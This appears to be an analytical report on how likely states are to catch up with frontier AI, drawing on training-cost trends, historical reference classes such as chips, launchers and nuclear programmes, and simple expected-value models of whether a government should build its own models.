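If current trends continue, the cost of training a model to a given level of capability will fall roughly 4.2-fold a year. Better methods cut the computing needed about 2.8-fold a year, and Epoch AI finds that a dollar spent on chips buys 1.49 times as much performance each year (2.8 × 1.49 ≈ 4.2). The table starts from an assumed cost of $1 billion to train the best model today.

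| Years from now | Cost of matching today's best model | Cost of training the best model at that time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 1 | $240 million | $3.5 billion |
| 2 | $56 million | $12 billion |
| 3 | $13 million | $43 billion |

If these trends hold, a state that stays a year behind the leaders needs about a fifteenth of their training budget. The earlier estimate of a tenth left out the falling price of computing power.

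The same method gives the wait for any fixed level. If the level costs *C* today, a state can spend *B* and the cost falls by a factor of *k* each year, the wait in years is

ln(C / B) / ln(k)

Suppose a decisive level would cost $10 billion today and a state can spend South Korea's $380 million on one training run. With *k* at 4.2, it would have to wait about 2.3 years. The value of *k* is disputed. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* proposes that methods improve much faster, which would shorten the wait to about nine months. A commenter on the post thought 60× was too high but that the usual estimate of about 3× was too low.

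The cost of using a model matters as well. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tracked the cost of running models on standard tests from April 2024 to November 2025 in *The Price of Progress*. The price of achieving a given score fell five- to tenfold a year, and they attribute about threefold of that to better algorithms. Meanwhile, the cost of running the best models rose three- to eighteenfold a year, because the models were larger and used more computing for reasoning. On one test of graduate-level science questions, about half of the measured progress was associated with higher spending.

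Falling prices help a latecomer only if older AI capabilities are still worth having, which depends on the task. Pilz and colleagues note that programs for reading handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a leader gains almost nothing from further progress and others catch up. In trading or litigation, by contrast, whoever has a slightly better model can take most of the reward. A latecomer's ability to break into computer systems may lose value as leaders use stronger models to find and repair the same weaknesses. Defence against biological weapons could be much harder, so a model that can help design them could stay dangerous long after better models appear.

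Most national programmes have mixed aims of this kind. A ministry may need a model for public services, which only has to meet a fixed standard, and also want its companies to compete with OpenAI. A single success rate cannot cover both aims.

### Why copying has become harder, and whether this applies to AI

The cost of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen, which suggests that latecomers can copy the leaders cheaply. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) reaches the opposite conclusion about advanced weapons. It argues that latecomers saved money by copying before the First World War, but that weapons have since become too complex for this, contrary to what many scholars had assumed.

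In 1905 the Japanese navy mostly used British-built warships. By 1912–13 Japan had commissioned two battleships that were faster and heavier than their British counterparts. Eighty years later, a much richer Japan developed the F-2 fighter from an American design. The F-2 cost at least twice as much as the original and was no better. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 had 1,000 lines of software, and the F-35 of 2015 had 5.6 million.

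Gilli and Gilli identify two obstacles to copying. First, a copier needs "absorptive capacity", meaning the laboratories, factories and skilled people to make use of what it learns. The Soviet Union obtained secret information about how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not precise enough to produce them. Second, much of the know-how is tacit, meaning that people acquire it through practice and cannot fully write it down. In an interview for The Diplomat (Gady, 2019, *Why China Can't Steal Its Way to Military-Technological Superiority*), Mauro Gilli rejected the common objection that enough political will can overcome these obstacles. He said that China had spent more than $20 billion on military jet engines in a decade and that its most advanced ones still exploded in ground tests.

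Later evidence is mixed. The Strategist's *Something old, something new* (2025) argues that two new Chinese combat aircraft designs should end the idea that China only copies the West, but their appearance alone does not show how well they perform. According to Military Times' *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (2026), a US Air Force analysis concludes that China overrates the technology itself and misses how American forces combine stealth with the rest of an air campaign. The Air Force is not a neutral judge, but its conclusion is consistent with the importance of tacit knowledge.

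Unlike a fighter jet, a finished AI model is a file of numbers, and anyone who has the file and enough suitable chips can run it. A spy who stole a leading model would have a working system, whereas the Soviet Union had the propeller secrets but could not make the propeller. The Gillis' argument is therefore weak when applied to using a given level of AI. It is stronger when applied to training the next model, which depends on experiments and judgement that the file does not contain.

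China's results fit this distinction only in part. Its AI companies have stayed within months of the frontier for years, which they could not have done just by running copied models, so their absorptive capacity is clearly high. Third countries that have ample money but still lag are better evidence for the Gillis' argument.

### Foreign help and denial

Denying states access to technology has delayed many programmes but stopped few determined ones. India tried to buy a rocket engine technology in the early 1990s and had to wait until 2014 to have it. China finished upgrading its Tianhe-2 supercomputer about three years late. North Korea built both a bomb and a satellite launcher under heavy sanctions.

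A delay matters more when the frontier keeps moving. A bomb built three years late works as well as one built on time, but at AI's recent pace, a three-year delay would leave a programme 42 points behind the frontier on Epoch's index, about twice as far as Mistral was in September. The delay also recurs if leading countries withhold each new generation of chips, as they have done in lithography.

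Foreign help has mattered most in chips. Of the ten chip programmes known to have either reached the frontier or fallen short, eight had open access to foreign technology, and six of those eight reached it. China is among the six because it reached the frontier with American machines. The Soviet Union and East Germany relied mainly on copying and smuggling, and both fell short. Malaysia and Brazil also fell short, despite having access. If access made no difference, there would still be about a 13% chance that both states without it were among the four failures. The numbers alone are therefore weak evidence, but the programmes' histories also suggest that access mattered.

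Leading countries and companies choose whom they help. The United States let Japan, South Korea and Taiwan learn from its companies partly because they were allies, and companies prefer partners who already have good engineers. Some of the success that seems to come from this help therefore comes from the advantages that made the recipients promising partners.

Suppliers can also withhold what a latecomer needs, as Russia did when it sold South Korea a rocket stage but kept its workings secret. Countries that rent access to American AI are in a similar position. Those that buy American chips are somewhat better off because they can at least practise training models.

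Denial has so far had a smaller effect on China's AI models than on its chips. China's best logic chips are at least two generations behind, but Kimi K3 was only four or five months behind the best American model. Chinese developers had some foreign chips, could learn from American models, and used their limited computing power efficiently. If the computing power needed for frontier training keeps growing fivefold each year, the chip shortage should hurt them more in future.

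### Leading or spreading

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, questions whether reaching the frontier is the right aim. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he argues that countries rise by spreading general-purpose technologies, which have uses across the whole economy, as electricity does, faster than their rivals. He thinks where the invention happens matters less. In an interview with The Wire China, he applies this to AI, arguing that political leaders are concentrating on the wrong things in the AI race and that the United States is better than China at spreading key technologies.

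If Ding is right, a state could fail by every measure of catching up and still gain most of the economic benefit, by helping its hospitals, factories and offices use models that others built. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, similarly told Pruet and colleagues that he thinks AI's military effect depends mainly on how well armed forces absorb it.

The argument has two weak points. A country can spread a technology only while it has access to it, and the United States showed in June 2026 that it can cut off foreign users of its best models overnight. Diffusion also takes years, and if AI has an abrupt and decisive threshold, the state that crosses it may not leave others that much time. Ding's historical cases are reassuring only if AI develops as gradually as electricity did.

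### The closest class

Chips are the closest overall match to frontier AI for a state that wants models near the world's best. Both frontiers move fast, both depend on an input that a few foreign companies control, and in both cases private firms sell to the world. The main difference is that reproducing year-old AI costs far less than reproducing a slightly older chip process. Nobody knows how much this lower cost helps a new state programme, so it justifies only a modest adjustment to the comparison.

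Other aims call for other classes:

| What the state wants | Closest class |
|---|---|
| A model that meets a set standard for its own use | Space launch, counting only whether the rocket reached orbit |
| One of the world's largest AI computing centres | Supercomputers, counting owners |
| Models within a year of the best | Chips |
| Models that foreign customers pay for | Airliners, with chips as a check |
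| A level of AI that protects its owner whatever rivals have | Nuclear weapons, if such a level exists |

Governments seldom say whether they aim to reach a fixed standard or keep up with a rising one. South Korea's target is 95% of the leading models' performance, which rises whenever those models improve, so the right comparison is chips, where the standard also keeps rising.

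## What chance of success the record implies for different states

The table shows the main counts for all the technologies. Each entry gives successes out of settled attempts, the success rate and, in brackets, the exact 95% interval. A dash means the grade has no separate count.

| Class | Reached the capability | Reached the frontier | Stayed ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 9/15, 60% (32–84%) | – | – |
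| Nuclear weapons, begun since 1970 | 3/9, 33% (7–70%) | – | – |
| Space launch | 11/15, 73% (45–92%) | 2/14, 14% (2–43%) | 1/13, 8% (0–36%) |
| Airliners | 7/9, 78% (40–97%) | 4/8, 50% (16–84%) | 2/8, 25% (3–65%) |
| Chips | 11/11, 100% (72–100%) | 6/10, 60% (26–88%) | 4/9, 44% (14–79%) |
| Supercomputers, owned | – | 8/10, 80% (44–97%) | – |
| Supercomputers, built | – | 2/5, 40% (5–85%) | 2/5, 40% (5–85%) |
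| Frontier AI | 6/6, 100% (54–100%) | 1/1, 100% (3–100%) | Open |

The 14% for space launch replaces the earlier 20%, which covered only programmes that had reached orbit. The new figure also counts Brazil, Iraq, South Africa and Spain, whose programmes had not, because the other classes include programmes that never got their technology to work.

The first column is of little use for forecasting AI, because every national programme with a settled result has already trained some kind of model. The other two columns matter more, but no class in them has more than fourteen attempts.

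### Weighting the classes

A forecaster who doesn't want to rely on one class can average the forecasts from several, giving more weight to the classes that most resemble AI. The weights are a matter of judgement, so the table shows the average under three different sets. Each class's forecast comes from the rule of succession (58% for chips at the frontier grade, for example).

| Weights | Space | Airliners | Chips | Supercomputers, built | Nuclear since 1970 | Reaches the frontier | Stays ten years |
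|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0% | 42% | 33% |
| Chips first | 10% | 20% | 50% | 20% | 0% | 50% | 39% |
| Denial | 25% | 0% | 25% | 0% | 50% | 37% | 33% |

"Chips first" treats chips as the closest match to frontier AI. "Denial" assumes that the outcome depends mainly on whether the leaders withhold an essential input, and it uses the 36% forecast for later bomb programmes in both columns because a bomb does not go out of date.

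The forecast for reaching the frontier differs by about twelve percentage points between the sets, and the forecast for staying there by about six. The choice of cases within a class matters almost as much. Counting only the chip programmes begun since 1990, including China's drive since 2014, lowers the chip forecast from 58% to 40% and the "chips first" average from 50% to 40%. Both effects are small compared with the interval for chips alone, which runs from 26% to 88%.

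### Adding a deadline

These rates are for success with no time limit. A government that expects AI to matter most in the next few years needs to know its chance of success by a certain date.

Suppose that 30% of programmes eventually succeed and that the successful ones take 17 years on average, about the figure for bomb projects begun since 1970. If a programme that will succeed has the same chance of doing so every year, the share of successes that arrive within *T* years is

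1 − e^(−T/m)

where *m* is the average time taken. For five years this is 1 − e^(−5/17), or about 25%. Multiplying by 30% gives about 8%, so roughly one programme in thirteen succeeds by then. If successes take seven years on average, like the early bomb projects, about half arrive within five years and the chance doubles to 15%.

| Average time taken by successes | Within 3 years | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | No deadline |
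|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 years | 10% | 15% | 23% | 30% |
| 17 years | 5% | 8% | 13% | 30% |

The assumption of a constant yearly chance is doubtful, because it makes success as likely in a programme's first year as in its fifteenth. In Hymans's list of bomb projects, the nine successful latecomers took 11.3 years on average. With a constant yearly chance, about two of the nine should have finished within three years and three within five, but none finished within three years and two within five. The prediction is closer at ten years, with five successes expected and six observed.

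The formula therefore overstates the chances of a new programme with a short deadline. If no programme can succeed in its first three years and the yearly chance of success is constant after that, the five-year figures fall from 15% to 12% and from 8% to 4%.

For AI, the seven-year average time to catch up is probably a better guide than the seventeen-year one. China announced its AI plan in 2017 and was within months of the frontier by 2023. Its memory makers reached the frontier in flash chips eight years after the government set up the Big Fund. But both averages are probably too low, because they leave out programmes still running, some of which will succeed late.

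Data centres can be built quickly. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that the fastest frontier data centre went up in about four months, and that the fastest planned gigawatt-scale site will take twelve. If a state can get the chips, most of the remaining wait is for people who know how to use them.

### States that have not started

Most governments that start catch-up programmes have some reason to think they can succeed, and many that doubt it never begin. The estimated chance of success for a state that has not started should therefore usually be lower than the success rate in the record.

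The size of the correction depends on how well governments judge their own chances. Suppose states' true chances are spread evenly between zero and 100%, and a government starts only if it thinks its chance is above 40%. If governments judge perfectly, those that start succeed 70% of the time on average, and those that hold back would have succeeded 20% of the time. If their judgement is worthless, both groups average 50%. Halfway between these extremes, the averages are 60% and 35%. The odds of success are then 1.5 to 1 for states that start and about 0.54 to 1 for those that hold back, or roughly a third as good.

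Dividing the odds by three is a reasonable correction if governments judge their chances moderately well. It turns a 50% chance into 25%, and a 20% chance into about 8%. Kahneman and Tversky's work on overconfident planners suggests that governments judge their chances poorly, in which case the correction should be smaller.

The nuclear record can't settle how likely a state that explored a bomb was to succeed if it tried to build one. Bleek counts thirty-one such states. On the count that seventeen of them launched a programme, fourteen never did. If none of the fourteen could have built a bomb, a state picked at random from the thirty-one had a 32% chance of success. If they were as able as the rest, the chance was 59%. Some of them were clearly able. Sweden, for example, held back because its leaders disagreed about whether a bomb would make it safer.

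In AI, states more often hold back because they lack the means. According to the World Economic Forum's *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026), more than 60 countries have published a national AI strategy, but only a handful have backed one with dedicated computing power. The correction applies to most of the others, but not to a rich country with good engineers that has stayed out because it trusts an ally to supply its models.

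### Four kinds of state

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but can use its market, regional standing or regulation to influence how others deploy their models. The definition does not consider how developed a country is, but the historical record suggests that a country's resources affect its chance of catching up.

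The next table sorts the settled attempts at a moving frontier by the kind of state that made them. It pools 37 attempts at the frontier grade, covering launchers, airliners, chips and home-built supercomputers.

| Kind of state | Reached the frontier | Stayed ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Large powers: China, India, the Soviet Union and Russia | 4/8, 50% (16–84%) | 1/6, 17% (0–64%) |
| Rich blocs and middle powers: Europe's joint programmes, Britain, France, Japan, South Korea, Spain, Taiwan, West Germany | 8/15, 53% (27–79%) | 7/15, 47% (21–73%) |
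| Other states | 2/14, 14% (2–43%) | 1/14, 7% (0–34%) |

The two successes among the other states are Brazil's Embraer and Singapore's Chartered Semiconductor. If the kind of state made no difference, a gap as large as the one between the second and third rows would arise by chance about 3% of the time. That figure overstates the evidence because the attempts are not independent, with Japan alone accounting for five.

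South Korea and Taiwan are also hard to classify, because both were poor when they started making chips and became rich partly by succeeding at it. Classing their two programmes with the other states changes the success rates to 6 in 13 (46%) for the middle row and 4 in 16 (25%) for the last.

No state with plenty of capital but little industry has tried to build its own technology at any of these four frontiers. Saudi Arabia bought a supercomputer that ranked seventh in the world, and Libya bought centrifuges that it never unpacked. Both states could buy the equipment, but Saudi Arabia also had a supplier that could make it work.

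The ranges below are illustrative chances that a state will have a model within about a year of the best, or level with it, five years after starting its programme.

| Kind of state | Examples | About a year behind | Level with the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large power with its own chip industry | China | 50–85% | 17–28% |
| Rich bloc or middle power | European Union, Japan, South Korea | 7–27% | 2–9% |
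| Capital-rich state using imported chips | Saudi Arabia, UAE | 4–18% | 1–6% |
| Small or poorer state | Most other countries | 2–10% | 1–3% |

For rich middle powers and small states, the upper ends of the "year behind" ranges use the rule-of-succession forecasts (53% and 19% respectively) and assume that successes take seven years on average. The lower ends divide the odds by three, to allow for a state that has not started, and assume an average of seventeen years. Without the deadline, a rich middle power's range would be 27% to 53%. Capital-rich states get the midpoint between the ranges for rich middle powers and small states, for lack of better evidence.

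China's best model in September 2026 was already less than a year behind the frontier, so its range is for the chance that it will still be that close in five years, rather than the chance of catching up. Of the twelve programmes that reached a moving frontier and whose later fate is known, nine were still there ten years later. Under the rule of succession, this implies a 71% chance of remaining there for ten years, or about 85% for five if the yearly risk of dropping out is constant. The lower end of the range, 50%, allows for China's shortage of advanced chips. It also matches the large powers' record, in which China's supercomputers stayed at the frontier and Russia's Superjet did not. Another large power starting now, such as India, has at best the same chance as the rich middle powers.

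The last column is a third of the one before it. Chinese developers are the only ones from a latecomer state to have come within a year of the leaders, and in more than three years they have not drawn level. Counting this as one case with no successes, the rule of succession gives a probability of one third.

The older record implies better odds. Nearly all of the nine programmes that stayed at a moving frontier had also drawn level with the leaders in some part of the market. Using a rate of nine in twelve instead of one in three would raise a rich middle power's upper figure for drawing level from 9% to 20%. That looks too high for AI, because the cost of competing at the frontier grows much faster in AI than in chips.

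The "year behind" figures are more open to dispute. Woodward and Rogoyski write that a determined state "can always build last year's model", which implies a chance close to 100% for any state with a few hundred million dollars and good engineers. Falling training costs support this claim, but the results of South Korea and Mistral so far do not, though neither has had long to catch up. If one of them comes within a year of the leaders by 2028, the 7–27% range will look much too low.

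The chances of success for states in the same row are also linked. A US decision to stop exporting AI chips would hurt South Korea, Japan and the European Union together, so a government cannot assume that its neighbours' programmes will succeed or fail independently.

### What experts expect

Published forecasts seldom give a particular country's chance of success. The closest comparison is a survey reported in Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, ran it between 30 April and 16 June 2026, asking foreign policy experts how widely the ability to develop frontier AI would be spread in 2035. Respondents answered on a slider from "two to three actors" to "dozens". Of the 362 responses, 46% leaned towards a few actors and 54% towards dozens. Only 10% fell near the middle.

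These percentages are shares of respondents, so 54% is not the experts' estimate of the chance of wide diffusion. In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal suggest that the two camps hold incompatible views of the technology. One expects better models to keep needing more computing power and so stay expensive, while the other expects breakthroughs to make frontier models smaller and cheaper.

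The historical record fits the first camp better. On the same assumptions as before, a rich middle power has an 11% to 38% chance of being within a year of the leaders by 2035. If ten such states tried, we would expect one to four to succeed, far short of dozens. Private companies also count under the question, but most of those needed to reach dozens would have to come from countries that have never hosted a frontier developer.

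The second camp would be right if "frontier" meant a fixed level. Epoch AI counts the notable models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The first was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. If trends continue, there will be about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The survey's respondents were told that the frontier moves, but some may still have been picturing many more actors having models like today's.

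The sample was also unusual. CFR recruited mostly through its own membership, 84% of those who gave a location were in North America, and 39% said they were familiar with technical developments in AI. Among respondents aged 65 or over, 32% expected concentration, compared with 61% of those aged 35 to 49. The survey closed four days after the US government cut off foreign access to Anthropic's best models, so few answers can reflect that episode.

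Analysts of national programmes, including Brookings, are more pessimistic than most of the survey's respondents, and the 2–9% range for the chance of drawing level is only slightly more optimistic than their view. Bego expects defence spending to let more states compete, which would raise the range, though mostly for states that already have strong arms and software industries.

### What a government gives up by not trying

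A government that has an offer of access to others' models in return for not building its own needs to know what the programme was worth. The simplest estimate is

forgone value = p × V − C

where *p* is the chance of success, *V* is the value of success and *C* is the cost that the government saves. *V* should include only what the state would gain beyond the models it could rent or download anyway.

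Suppose that having its own models within a year of the best would be worth an extra $100 billion to a rich middle power, and that the programme would cost $8 billion. The government would break even with an 8% chance of success. At 27%, the top of its range, it would give up an expected $19 billion by not trying. At 7%, it would save an expected $1 billion by not trying. The break-even point lies inside the range, so the record alone is not enough to decide whether such a state should start.

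Cheap programmes can break even with a much lower chance of success. South Korea has committed about $380 million, so if success were worth $10 billion, it would break even at a chance of under 4%. But spending so little also lowers its chance of success, and no class has enough cases to show how quickly the odds improve with money.

The formula can understate the loss, because a programme that never reaches its aim may still leave something behind. East Germany's chips were a commercial disaster, but the engineers it trained helped to bring Siemens and AMD to Dresden. If *S* is what an unsuccessful programme leaves, the estimate becomes

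forgone value = p × V + (1 − p) × S − C

If *S* is $4 billion, the middle power with a 7% chance of success loses about $2.7 billion by not trying, whereas under the simpler formula it would save money by not trying.

Part of *S* is bargaining power. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* describes how countries can benefit politically from a nuclear programme without having a weapon. They can threaten to build one, threaten to build one and retaliate later if attacked, or leave rivals unsure of what they have. Many scholars doubt that this makes a country safer, while others think it works nearly as well as having the bomb. The chapter takes a position between these views. Brazil gained something similar from an unfinished rocket when it joined the missile control regime on terms that let it keep the launcher.

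An AI programme would probably give a state less leverage of this kind, because the leading states have much less to fear from a model two years behind their own than from a nearly finished bomb. An unfinished programme can also bring losses beyond the money spent on it, as when Israel bombed Syria's reactor. AI skills go out of date as the frontier advances, so *S* shrinks if the government stops the programme and the engineers leave.

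A government can also stop early. If spending the first $2 billion reliably showed whether the middle power's programme would work, the government would spend the other $6 billion only in the 7% of cases where the programme would succeed. The expected cost would fall from $8 billion to about $2.4 billion, and a programme that looked like a small loss would be worth about $4.6 billion even without *S*. Real programmes rarely give such clear early evidence, and ministries are slow to act on bad news, so the true saving is smaller.

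Two considerations, however, favour giving up a programme. Winter-Levy argues that control of something the leading AI companies need, such as a part of the chip supply chain, is useful to a middle power in almost every future. If the $8 billion could buy such control instead, the saving would be worth more than $8 billion. Giving up a programme also need not be permanent. Finke found that arms and environmental treaties mostly let members withdraw, and recommends four months' notice for an agreement limiting AI. A state that could leave on those terms would be delaying its programme rather than abandoning it, though even a short delay would leave it further behind a moving frontier.
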